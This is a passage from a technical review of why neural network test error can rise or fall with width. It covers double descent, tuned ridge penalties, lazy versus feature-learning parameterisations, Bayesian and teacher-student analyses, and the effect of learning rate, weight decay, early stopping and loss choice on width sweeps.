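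Nakkiran and colleagues used the same weakness to build a counterexample in which more data hurts tuned ridge regression. Their model has two features. With probability 98%, an example has only the first feature on and a label of 1. Otherwise, only the second feature is on and the label is +20 or −20 at random, so the right weight for that feature is zero. The best achievable expected error is about 8.157 with one training example and about 8.179 with two, and 8 of that is irreducible. The second example almost doubles the chance that the training set contains a noisy label, and the penalty needed to control that label's effect also shrinks the weight on the clean feature.

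### Guaranteeing a falling curve by selection

Cross-validation offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a good ridge penalty. For example, Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues use a subsampling procedure that keeps the best of several sample sizes. They call this approach risk monotonisation, and it can be used with almost any prediction method.

That guarantee applies to the amount of data, since discarding examples can only raise the number of features per example. For a width sweep, the equivalent is to treat width as an upper limit, train networks at several widths up to it, and pick the best on held-out data. In the right-hand column above, someone allowed ten features per example would use 1.4 and get an error of 3.35 instead of 3.74. Apart from mistakes in selection, the selected network's error can't rise as the limit increases, though the widest network may still be worse than a narrower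 one. The procedure also needs extra training runs and enough held-out data to distinguish small differences.

### A penalty schedule that creates the peak

A penalty can change with width without being tuned at each width. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting* (Yu, 2025) analyses networks of any depth with a path penalty. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to the output. The basic penalty multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path and adds up the products over all paths. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's outputs and this penalty unchanged, but changes the ordinary weight decay penalty.

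Yu chooses a penalty at each width strong enough that an upper bound on the error can be proved. One part of the bound falls with width because larger networks can approximate the target better. The other part grows with the number of parameters up to the interpolation threshold and then stays constant. Yu also proves lower bounds on the error, since a peak in the upper bound alone would not prove a peak in the error. These lower bounds hold wherever training stops at a local minimum. Together, the results show that as width increases, error falls, rises to a peak at the threshold and falls again to a plateau. As the training set grows, the peak grows without limit relative to both the earlier low point and the plateau.

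This peak comes from the penalty rather than from overfitting, and it occurs where the required penalty is strongest. The prescribed penalty exceeds the noise level at every width, so the error has no variance part. Below the threshold, the penalty required by the guarantee grows with each added parameter, and it pulls the network's outputs towards zero. With ReLU units, the error at the training inputs is at least the amount by which the penalty exceeds the noise level, up to the size of the target.

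Yu proves that no single penalty, used at all widths, can both satisfy the guarantee near the threshold and reach the final plateau. This doesn't conflict with the theorems about tuned penalties, because the penalty schedule is designed to give a provable bound, not to minimise the error at each width. A weaker penalty near the threshold might give a lower error, but the proof would not cover it. Yu does not claim that shrinkage explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty.

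### From fixed features to trained networks

Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that tuning also helps in models the proofs don't cover. On 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, random features models with too weak a penalty showed double descent as the number of features grew, and the best penalty removed it. The researchers also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for a million steps each, across many widths and several strengths of weight decay. Double descent appears in this setting without added label noise. With the best weight decay at each width, test error was "largely monotonic", and no single strength was best at every width.

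Anyone repeating this experiment should choose the weight decay on held-out images that are not used for the final curve, because picking the lowest of several test errors introduces the same bias as picking the best of several seeds.

The theorems also leave out much of what weight decay does in a trained network. In a random features model, the penalty acts only on the last layer and the fit has an exact solution. In a trained network, weight decay usually acts on every layer, so it also changes which features the network learns, and gradient descent may not find the best fit. The infinite-width kernel limit is also less certain to be the best model, because a narrower network may learn better features.

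Simon and colleagues state a hypothetical theorem they would like to have for trained networks, that at a fixed number of examples, the lowest error over all training settings is strictly lower for a wider network. They prove only the random features case. The training settings include the step size and the scale of the starting weights as well as the penalty, so a floor in a sweep that tunes only weight decay would not refute the theorem. The sweeps of Geiger and colleagues illustrate how settings other than the penalty can matter, since their ensemble error depended on width when the output scale was fixed and hardly at all when the scale changed with width.

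There appears to be no general guarantee that more width always helps networks that train their hidden layers, even with regularisation tuned at every width. Nakkiran and colleagues left the question open for nonlinear models and suggested that a guarantee may require new kinds of penalty, designed to help when the model's size is close to the number of examples.

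## When does a network that learns its own features do best at a finite width?

The theorems about tuned regularisation cover models with fixed hidden features. Under the ordinary recipe, a network that trains its hidden layers approaches the lazy limit as it widens, where its features barely change during training. Extra width therefore reduces the initialisation variance but also erodes any advantage the network had from learning features, which no ridge penalty can restore.

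Here is an invented example of how the two effects combine. Suppose an ensemble of networks with fully adapted features has an error of 20%, and an ensemble of lazy networks has an error of 23%. Between those extremes, let the ensemble error at width h be 20 + 3h/(h + 1,000)%, and suppose that using a single network adds 750/h percentage points because of variance.

| Width h | Ensemble error | Variance penalty | Error of a single network |
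|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20.60 | 3.00 | 23.60 |
| 500 | 21.00 | 1.50 | 22.50 |
| 1,000 | 21.50 | 0.75 | 22.25 |
| 2,000 | 22.00 | 0.38 | 22.38 |
| 4,000 | 22.40 | 0.19 | 22.59 |
| Infinity | 23.00 | 0 | 23.00 |

The ensemble's error rises with every increase in width, while the single network's error is lowest at 1,000 units. At very large widths h, the remaining feature learning keeps the error about 3,000/h points below the limit of 23%, while the variance raises it by 750/h. Both terms shrink at the same rate, as Geiger and colleagues had estimated, so the larger constant determines whether the single network's error approaches the limit from below or above. If the variance penalty were four times as large, the single network's error would fall all the way to 23%, and a sweep with one network per width would not show that the features were being lost.

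### How far each hidden unit has to move

The scaling of the network's output decides whether feature learning survives at large width. In a network with one hidden layer, the tangent-kernel parameterisation writes the output as

f(x) = (1/√h) · Σᵢ cᵢ σ(aᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where σ is the activation function and all the weights start as random numbers of size about 1. Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If all h terms of the sum move in the same direction, each has to move by only 1/√h, because h × 1/√h × 1/√h = 1. That is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000, from a starting size of about 1, so very wide networks are lazy.

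The mean-field parameterisation divides the sum over hidden units by the width h instead of √h. Each term in the sum then has to change by about 1 at every width, so the hidden units must change no matter how many there are.

In deep networks, the crossover between lazy training and feature learning depends on α√h, where α multiplies the output and h is the width. Geiger and colleagues explained this with a heuristic argument about time. The input to each hidden unit changes at a rate of about 1/(α√h), while lazy training fits the data in a time that does not depend on α or h. If α√h is large, training finishes before these inputs change appreciably. If it is small, the network has not yet fitted the data at time α√h, by which point the inputs have changed by about as much as their starting size. The group's measurements support the argument, since the relative change in the tangent kernel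 over training depended on α and h only through α√h, and in the lazy regime it fell as 1/(α√h).

They also used the tangent kernel of a fully trained network as a fixed kernel method, and its test error was essentially the same as the network's. At least in that experiment, the effect of feature learning can be described as replacing a generic similarity measure with one suited to the task.

Most practical networks use the standard parameterisation, which has no prefactor and instead starts the weights at about 1/√n for a unit with n inputs. Dividing every tangent-kernel weight by √n turns one form into the other without changing the function, but training differs because a gradient step of size η on the standard weights has the same effect as a step of size ηn on the tangent-kernel ones. The step size therefore has to shrink roughly as one over the width to keep training stable, and the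 network again moves towards lazy training. Layers also train at different speeds. With 784 inputs and 10,000 units per hidden layer, the first layer's effective step is about 13 times smaller than the second's, whereas at width 784 the two are equal.

The maximal-update parameterisation extends the mean-field idea to deep networks, so that training changes the activity of every hidden layer by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider.

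| Parameterisation | Starting weights and scaling | Change in the hidden units as width grows | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Weights of size 1/√n, no prefactor | Shrinks, if the step size keeps training stable | Lazy |
| Tangent-kernel | Weights of size 1, sums divided by √n | Shrinks as 1/√h | Lazy |
| Mean-field and maximal-update | Output smaller by a further factor of √h | Stays the same | Feature learning |

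Preserving feature learning helps only if the learned features work better than the random ones. Geiger and colleagues found that the advantage of lazy training in fully connected networks also held for handwritten letters and for CIFAR-10 photographs flattened into lists of numbers. Convolutional networks had gained from feature learning on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST they did best in a narrow range of intermediate α.

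The amount of data may matter too. In a companion experiment with convolutional networks on MNIST, the same group found that test error fell as n^(−1/3) for lazy networks and as n^(−1/2) for networks that learned features, where n is the number of training examples. At those rates, 64 times as much data cuts the error 4-fold for lazy networks and 8-fold for feature-learning ones. If this holds more widely, the floor caused by lost feature learning should get deeper, in relative terms, as datasets grow.

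### The unpooled convolutional network

The best-known floor of this kind comes from *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), a large comparison of finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10. It covers fully connected networks and two kinds of convolutional network, pooled and unpooled. In both kinds, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel. A pooled network averages each channel's grid before the final classification, while an unpooled one gives every position in the grid its own output weights.

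The fully connected and pooled networks improved steadily with width in both the standard and the tangent-kernel parameterisation. The unpooled network also improved steadily in the standard parameterisation, but in the tangent-kernel parameterisation it did best at an intermediate width. Every network in that sweep was overparameterised, so the rise in error at larger widths was not the peak of double descent.

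Their accuracies at single widths help to explain the difference. The networks below have 2,048 units per layer if fully connected and 512 channels if convolutional, all in the tangent-kernel parameterisation. The plain recipe uses small steps and no weight decay. The infinite-width column gives the tangent kernel's result, computed directly.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | One network, plain recipe | Ensemble of 64, plain recipe | One network with weight decay, large steps and early stopping | Infinite width |
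|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, unpooled | 60.7% | 71% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 85% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

For the fully connected network, the ensemble and the infinite network have the same accuracy. Variance accounts for all of the single network's lower accuracy, and width removes variance, so accuracy should improve steadily as the network widens. The unpooled network can beat its infinite counterpart by more than ten points, but only with a training recipe that moves it out of lazy training, and it can lose that advantage as it widens.

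The pooled network is harder to fit into this account. Even with the plain recipe, one network of 512 channels beat the infinite-width result of 77% by 3.6 points. Accuracy would have to fall back to 77% if a sweep with that recipe reached large enough widths, yet Lee and colleagues saw only improvement. Their widest pooled networks may still have been far from the limit. In the runs with weight decay and large steps, those settings may also explain the improvement, since Lee and colleagues found that both can keep even wide networks from behaving like the kernel. In either case, the steady improvement describes only the widths they tried and does not show that the lazy limit is best.

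Lee and colleagues explain the unpooled result in terms of translation equivariance. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so if an object moves left in the image, the layer's response moves left too. Pooling averages over positions, which makes the output approximately invariant to where the object is. An unpooled network has equivariant hidden layers but no built-in invariance. At infinite width, its equivariance provably has no effect on the output, because the independent output weights at different positions cancel any comparison between positions. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network can benefit from equivariance only when it is far from the kernel limit, which requires moderate width.

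They tested this by shifting and cropping the test images. The accuracy of a wide unpooled network fell as fast as that of a fully connected one, which has no equivariance. An unpooled network with 128 channels and some weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The conjecture predicts this, but the two unpooled networks also differed in weight decay, so the test does not isolate the effect of width. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the same architecture improved steadily in the standard parameterisation. Weight decay may be part of the reason, because its effective strength scales differently with width in the two parameterisations.

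### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. It predicts by averaging the network's outputs over the posterior. This involves no optimiser or random seed, so, as in a very large ensemble, there is no initialisation variance for extra width to reduce.

In 2019, Aitchison's *Why bigger is not always better* gave the simplest example of a Bayesian network with a best finite width. It has 4 inputs, H hidden units without an activation function, and 10 outputs, and it learns from 20 examples. Averaging over the output weights leaves a kernel method, in which the similarity between inputs x and x′ is

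k(x, x′) = x · M x′, with M = (1/H) W Wᵀ,

where W holds the first-layer weights, which start with variance 1/4. The data can reshape the kernel only to the extent that the prior allows M to vary. Each diagonal entry of M averages 1/4, and its relative spread is √(2/H), or 100% at 2 hidden units, 50% at 8 and 10% at 200. At infinite width M is exactly a quarter of the identity matrix, and the network is ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

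Aitchison generated the training labels from a similar network but altered its input, for instance by setting three of the four numbers to zero. The fitted networks still received all four numbers. Test performance was best at a finite number of hidden units and got worse beyond it. In this example, that is because the right kernel depends on only one of the four inputs. A narrow network can move M towards such a kernel, whereas an infinitely wide one has to treat all four inputs alike.

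The best width depends on how well the model matches the data. When Aitchison kept the same inputs but generated the labels from a network with 1, 2 or 4 hidden units, the best model had the matching width, as Bayesian theory requires. Extra width hurts in his examples because the wide network's prior is concentrated on the wrong kernel.

In deep linear networks, he found that the prior variance of the kernel grows with the number of layers and is inversely proportional to the width, so a deeper network can be wider before it loses its flexibility. He also found that the hidden layers adapt to the labels at any width if one uses the single most probable set of weights, but stay close to the prior if one averages over the posterior and the network is much wider than its number of outputs. Training with weight decay resembles a search for the most probable weights, so part of the Bayesian case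 against width may not apply to trained networks.

Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of width from that of capacity. Widening an ordinary network lets it represent more functions, which can mask any harm from the added width. They therefore studied deep Gaussian processes, in which each hidden unit is a flexible random function. These models can approximate any reasonable function even with one unit per layer, so their width affects only the prior.

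Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) proved that a deep Gaussian process converges to a single-layer one as its width goes to infinity. They illustrate the effect with a noisy step function. A model with two layers of width 1 fits the jump because its first layer can stretch the input around the jump without stretching it elsewhere. As the width grows, the model approaches one whose kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, so it cannot be smooth in one place and abrupt in another. In their experiments, the best width was usually 1 or 2.

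Ordinary networks need more units before they have enough capacity. Pleiss and Cunningham found that performance improved up to some width and then declined, both for Bayesian networks and for conventional networks trained with an L2 penalty (weight decay). On datasets with few inputs and up to 1,000 examples, the best networks had at most 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the best width was about 500 for sufficiently deep networks. They conclude that wide models do well "in spite of—not because of—large width".

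That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for trained networks. They report that the decline does not necessarily occur without an L2 penalty or with a very weak one. The conclusion also fits poorly with the steady improvement that Lee and colleagues saw in fully connected networks on the same dataset. In their sweeps with weight decay, Lee and colleagues chose its strength by accuracy on held-out images, from a grid that included zero. When an L2 penalty represents a Gaussian prior, the prior fixes the penalty's strength. The disagreement may therefore come more from the penalty than from the width, as it did in the solvable model with a final ascent.

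### Examples per unit of width

In the lazy limit, the width goes to infinity while the dataset stays the same size. Practical networks are seldom in that situation. A network with 500 units per layer and 50,000 training images has 100 examples per unit in each layer. Physicists who study Bayesian networks therefore use another limit, in which the number of examples P and the width N grow together at a fixed ratio P/N.

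For deep networks without activation functions, this limit has an exact solution, and finite-width effects depend on P/N, the ratio of training examples to width. A network of width 1,000 therefore behaves almost like an infinitely wide one when trained on 100 examples, but not when trained on 100,000. With ten times as much data, a network would need to be about ten times as wide for these effects to fade.

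Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to deep networks with activation functions. They assumed that the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel follow a Wishart distribution (the distribution of a table of inner products between random Gaussian vectors), with a variance that falls as 1/N. A network with L hidden layers then needs at most L numbers to describe how the data change its kernel. They checked the predictions by sampling from the posterior of real networks with up to about ten layers and about a thousand examples. In one set of runs on MNIST with 200 units per layer, the theory matched the test error almost perfectly. It failed systematically when the depth and the amount of data were both large. The theory is an approximation, not a proof, because it assumes the distribution of the fluctuations.

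Their framework suggests why architecture matters. Members of the group had earlier found that, in a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, finite width only multiplies the whole infinite-width kernel by a number that depends on the data. All similarities scale by the same factor, so the network cannot learn to give some patterns more weight than others. In convolutional networks, finite width rescales the kernel locally, so some parts of the image can count more than others. This agrees with results from trained networks, where convolutional networks do better away from the lazy limit and fully connected ones usually do not.

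Baglioni and colleagues also compared the standard scaling with the mean-field one at fixed P/N. In their theory, the mean-field networks generalise better mainly because their predictions scatter less as width grows, and strong adaptation of the average prediction contributes little. They covered only P comparable to N, which is small for modern datasets, and feature learning might matter more with many examples per unit.

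### Effective width

A floor can also appear in a network that never becomes lazy, because the data do not suffice to learn every feature of the target. Nguyen and Barbier (2026) analysed this case in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. Their labels come from a fixed network, called the teacher, and they train a second network, the student, to reproduce it from noisy examples. The teacher has k = 100 hidden units and d = 200 random inputs:

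y = Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(2 wᵢ · x) + noise.

Each direction wᵢ is a feature, and vᵢ sets its importance. The importances follow a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β), and their squares add up to 1. With β = 1, the first feature accounts for 61% of the total squared importance, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%.

The students have one hidden layer of 10 to 100 units and train for 10,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser. Each point on the curves is the average of nine runs. For a given amount of data, test error falls as the student gets wider, up to a critical width, and then rises. When β = 1, it falls roughly as one over the width. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher has lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. A second width sweep uses β = 1.2 and a new teacher for each run.

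The explanation starts from a threshold. Nguyen and Barbier find that it is possible to learn feature i only if

(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ,

where n is the number of examples, Δ is the noise variance, ε is the remaining test error of the best possible predictor, and λ is a constant that depends on the activation function. The left-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. The remaining error appears in it because features that the student has not yet learned act as extra noise for all the others. Below the threshold, no method can recover anything of the feature's direction. Just above it, the best estimate is already substantially aligned with the true direction. As the data grow, features cross the threshold one after another, in order of importance.

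The effective width k_c is the number of features above the threshold. Since vᵢ² falls as i^(−2β), the last learnable feature satisfies (n/d) · k_c^(−2β) ≈ constant, which gives

k_c ≈ constant × (n/d)^(1/(2β)),

until k_c reaches the teacher's full width. With β = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so four times the data doubles the effective width. If 40,000 examples were enough for 20 features, 160,000 would be enough for 40 and a million for all 100.

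A student of width h has test error from both the features it has no room for and the features it fits. A missed feature adds about vᵢ², and a fitted one adds an amount proportional to d/n, because the student must estimate d weights from n examples. This rough calculation uses β = 1 and assumes that each fitted unit adds 0.001 of the total squared importance at one amount of data, and a quarter of that with four times as many examples.

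| Student width | Cost of missed features | Total error | Total error, four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| 25 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| 75 | 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The best width moves from about 25 to about 50. Adding a unit lowers test error as long as the importance of the next feature exceeds the error added by fitting it, and more data reduces that error.

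How quickly the best width grows depends on how steeply importance falls. For the same model, the scaling laws of Nguyen and Barbier give:

| β | Growth in best width from four times the data | Data needed to double the best width | Error left after four times the data, at the best width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 2.6× | 67% |
| 1 | 2× | 4× | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.8× | 5.3× | 45% |
| 2 | 1.4× | 16× | 35% |

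If importance falls exponentially, as e^(−i/5), quadrupling the data adds only three or four learnable features, however many there were before.

### What is derived and what is conjectured

The formula for effective width rests on unproved assumptions. Nguyen and Barbier use a leave-one-out argument, which isolates one feature and treats the uncertainty about all the others as noise. They assume that this noise is Gaussian, and that the alignment between each estimated feature and the true one has a predictable value in large networks. Physicists use such assumptions routinely, and mathematicians have proved them in simpler models.

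To sample from the exact posterior, Nguyen and Barbier started the first k_c features at their true values and the rest at random. The samples agreed closely with the predicted errors and alignments. Nguyen and Barbier state that this agreement does not verify k_c, the number of learned features, because the simulations began with that many features already learned.

Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that a network trained with Adam learns features in the same order as the best possible predictor, but needs a somewhat stronger signal for each one. If the two signal thresholds differ only by a constant factor, the exponents stay the same. Trained students with a width near the predicted k_c approximately followed the predicted power laws in the amount of data, except at the largest datasets, where about 5% of the weakest features remained unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether Adam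 or their training settings caused this.

The constants are unknown in practice, and so is β for any real dataset. The theory gives the rate at which the best width should grow, but an experimenter would still need one width sweep to find its starting value.

At 40,000 examples, the whole sweep lies below the interpolation threshold, and its floor is the bottom of the textbook U in the double descent curve. Even the widest student, with 100 units, has 20,100 weights, about half the number of noisy labels, so it cannot fit its training data exactly. No student was wider than the teacher, so the experiment does not show whether error would fall again at several hundred units.

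The rise in error does not mean that extra units are harmful in themselves, since the best possible predictor in this model has the teacher's full width. That predictor uses information about how the teacher was generated, and it averages over all directions for features below the threshold, so those features add no spurious detail to its predictions. The wide student trained with Adam does worse because it fits noise in those directions. Better regularisation might close much of the gap, in which case this floor would resemble the ones that tuned penalties remove in simpler models.

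Nguyen and Barbier, however, extended the calculation to teachers with two hidden layers and found that the first layer's units become learnable together, once the number of examples reaches a constant multiple of that layer's width times d. Only the second layer's effective width grows gradually. In that model, there is no theoretical reason to make a student's first layer narrower than the teacher's, so a sweep that varies both layers together might have a shallower floor or none.

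### Sweeps that hold feature learning constant

If the drift into the lazy regime causes a floor, a sweep without that drift should not have one. The evidence for this is fairly good in small networks. Geiger and colleagues ran sweeps at fixed α√h, in which the ensemble error was nearly flat and the error of single networks fell towards it as width grew, then levelled off. The average function was therefore about equally good at each width, and what changed was how much individual networks scattered around it. Baglioni and colleagues' finding that mean-field networks improve with width mainly through lower variance is consistent with this.

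Geiger and colleagues took most of their measurements on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, using networks with three hidden layers and no weight decay, and every network fitted its training data. Their results therefore cannot rule out a floor in networks too small to fit noisy labels, such as the student networks studied by Nguyen and Barbier, or in networks whose weight decay becomes too strong or too weak as they widen.

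Keeping α√h constant holds feature learning constant as width grows, but not necessarily at the best level. If the value is poorly chosen, test error will fall smoothly to a poor limit. An experimenter would first tune α at one width that is practical to train, then shrink it as 1/√h. If α = 0.1 works best at 100 units, the matching values are 0.05 at 400 units and 0.01 at 10,000.

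## Which training choices bend or flatten a width sweep?

The output scale α is one of many settings that a sweep usually holds fixed. Experimenters typically use the same learning rate, weight decay, training length and loss function at every width. These settings affect narrow and wide networks differently, so choices that suit a width of 500 can raise test error at a width of 5,000, and on a plot the result looks like a floor.

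### A rise that a larger learning rate removed

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, varied the width of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, as Belkin's group had done. Past the interpolation threshold, test loss fell as the width grew from about 50 to about 1,000, then rose again in wider networks, which they call "double ascent". They added no wrong labels, so label noise is an unlikely cause.

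They then trained the network of width 5,000 with four recipes, all of which brought the training loss to zero:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Test loss at width 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

The tenfold larger learning rate cut the test loss by more than 90% and restored double descent. In the original sweep, Kim and colleagues had used a rate of 0.01 up to width 2,000 and 0.001 above it. The lower rate probably caused most of the rise in test loss, but it can't explain any upturn between widths 1,000 and 2,000.

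Kim and colleagues suggest that the wide networks had not trained for long enough. After a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent keeps moving towards a solution with small weights, but extremely slowly. At the pace of the last 60,000 epochs in the table, the loss would take about 1.5 million more epochs to reach 0.048.

Training time can't be the whole explanation, though. When steps are small, the weights follow nearly the same path at any learning rate, and how far they get depends on the rate times the number of steps. So 40,000 epochs at 0.001 should be equivalent to 4,000 epochs at 0.01, yet the test loss was 0.515 for the first and 0.048 for the second. The larger steps seem to have led to a different solution. Lee and colleagues describe a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which even a wide network trained above a critical learning rate leaves the sharply curved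 region of the loss where it started and settles in a flatter one.

This problem does not show up in the training error. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fitted a function of five inputs from 500 noisy examples and multiplied their usual learning rates by factors between 2/3 and 3/2. Below width 500, the test error hardly changed. Above it, the larger factors changed the test error noticeably, while the training error went to zero in every case.

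The size of the starting weights may matter as well. To show how much worse networks do without learning features, Kim and colleagues froze the first layer of networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units and trained only the second. The networks fitted the training images perfectly but had very large test errors, whereas Belkin's random features models did well at large sizes. One difference is that the frozen weights had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 14 times the usual 1/√784, while the second layer's weights started with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the units are ReLU, the outputs of an untrained network of width 5,000 have a standard deviation of about 23, which grows as the square root of the width. Training corrects these random outputs near the training images but leaves much of them elsewhere, so error can rise with width.

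The remedy is to subtract the untrained network's output from every prediction. Lee and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from 47.8% to 53.2%.

### Why the right learning rate depends on width

Consider the last layer of a network, whose output f is a weighted sum of h hidden units with activations xᵢ. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to f, one training step on a single example changes each weight by −ηgxᵢ. The output on that example then changes by

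−ηg · Σᵢ xᵢ² ≈ −ηgh,

when the activations are of size about 1. The same learning rate therefore moves the output 100 times as far at width 10,000 as at width 100. With the squared error ½(f − y)², the slope g is the gap f − y, so a step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 1, the step closes the gap exactly. If ηh is 3, the gap doubles and changes sign at every step, and training diverges. This is why squared error calls for the 1/h rule that pushes wide networks towards lazy training.

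In practice, the best learning rates fall more slowly, often as about 1/√h. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, attribute the difference to the loss function. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. Its slope with respect to a class's output is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the right one. This slope always lies between −1 and 1, so an output that overshoots does not make the next step any bigger.

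For stochastic gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, they derive these regimes in the limit of infinite width:

| Learning rate as width h grows | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/h or faster | Stable | Stable |
| Falls more slowly than 1/h, but at least as fast as 1/√h | Diverges | Outputs grow, but loss, gradients and activations stay bounded |
| Falls more slowly than 1/√h | Diverges | Diverges |

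At exactly 1/√h, the hidden layers change by an amount that does not depend on width. The floor caused by lost feature learning may therefore appear under a 1/h rule but not under a 1/√h rule, even with the same network and data.

An abrupt cut in the learning rate is riskier than a gradual one. From width 2,000 to width 5,000, the 1/h rule lowers the rate 2.5-fold and the 1/√h rule 1.6-fold, while Kim and colleagues lowered it tenfold. But no formula fully replaces tuning. Haas and colleagues kept the usual starting weights and gave each layer its own learning rate, following the maximal-update rules, and the best base rate on image datasets still changed with width.

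### The same weight decay penalises widths unequally

Weight decay adds (λ/2) Σ w² to the loss, over the weights w. For the same function, the weights of a layer with n inputs are √n times as large in the tangent-kernel parameterization as in the standard one, so the same λ penalizes them n times as much.

If a fully connected network is widened from 128 to 2,048 units with λ held constant in the tangent-kernel form, the equivalent penalty in the standard form grows 16-fold on the later layers. It stays the same on the first layer, because the number of pixels does not change. Holding λ constant in the standard form therefore gives a different sweep, even though the reported weight decay is the same at every width in both.

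Lee and colleagues found that the choice affects results. Weight decay raised the accuracy of their fully connected network by 8.1 points in the tangent-kernel form, from 46.2% to 54.3%, but by only 2.0 points in the standard form, from 47.8% to 49.8%. They therefore proposed a correction that gives each layer l of a standard network its own strength,

λₗ = λ · nₗ,

where nₗ is the number of inputs to that layer. This reproduces the tangent-kernel penalty exactly. In their tests on a fully connected network and two narrow convolutional ones, the correction made weight decay more helpful to standard networks. It does not guarantee the best strength at every width.

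The learning rate also changes how much weight decay shrinks the weights in a fixed number of steps. Under plain gradient descent, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the correction from the data. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, a weight that the data don't affect shrinks to 8% of its starting size in 50,000 steps. With η = 0.01, it shrinks only to 78%. Lowering the learning rate for the widest networks therefore also weakens their weight decay, unless they train for longer.

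The floor in Lee and colleagues' unpooled convolutional network is harder to explain this way. They searched eight learning rates and five weight decays at every width, so a badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely cause. Weight decay is harder to rule out, because the non-zero values they tried were spaced a factor of 100 apart, and the best value for the widest networks may lie between two of them.

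### What early stopping hides

Early stopping means ending training when error on held-out images stops improving, even if the network has not fitted its training data. It acts much like a ridge penalty. Along a direction in which the training data vary with strength s, a linear model trained for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) learns a share 1 − e^(−st) of the signal. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t learns a share st/(st + 1). These shares are 9.5% and 9.1% when st is 0.1, and almost 100% and 91% when st is 10. Lee and colleagues found the same correspondence in kernel methods on real images.

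The peak in test error at the interpolation threshold comes from directions that gradient descent learns last, so stopping early should shrink it. Stopping early also lowers effective model complexity, which moves the threshold towards wider networks. If every run stops before it fits the training data, test error may fall steadily across the sweep where longer training would have produced a peak.

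The effect of early stopping varies with the architecture. When Lee and colleagues added it to weight decay, the unpooled network's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.9% in the tangent-kernel form and from 57.2% to 67.1% in the standard form. The fully connected network gained nothing, and the pooled network gained nothing or lost half a point. Early stopping can therefore change a width sweep of unpooled networks considerably.

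Training every width for the same number of epochs has a related problem, because networks of different widths may fit the data at different speeds. Lee and colleagues instead chose enough steps that every setting with an ordinary learning rate could exceed 99% training accuracy on a sample of 5,000 images.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

The choice of loss function can move the peak as well as change the stable learning rate. In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) derived a lower bound on a trained network's test loss from how much its loss on a new example changes when that example is added to the training set. Apart from a term close to the training loss, the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero curvature of the training loss at the solution. They show that the bound diverges at the interpolation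 threshold, which produces the peak.

The loss function affects this curvature. With squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is constant. With cross-entropy and two classes, it is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it falls as the network becomes more confident, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The bound of Singh and colleagues also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Under cross-entropy, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the result depends on when training stops.

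Even without label noise, test loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, by an amount that depends on the loss function. For example, suppose two hypothetical networks both classify 70% of test images correctly. The narrower one gives the true class a probability of 0.9 when its prediction is correct and 0.05 when it is wrong. The wider one is more confident, and its probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01.

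| Measure on test images | Narrower network | Wider network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | None |
| Squared error on the right class | 0.278 | 0.295 | +6% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 1.40 | +44% |

Accuracy shows a plateau, while cross-entropy shows a steep rise.

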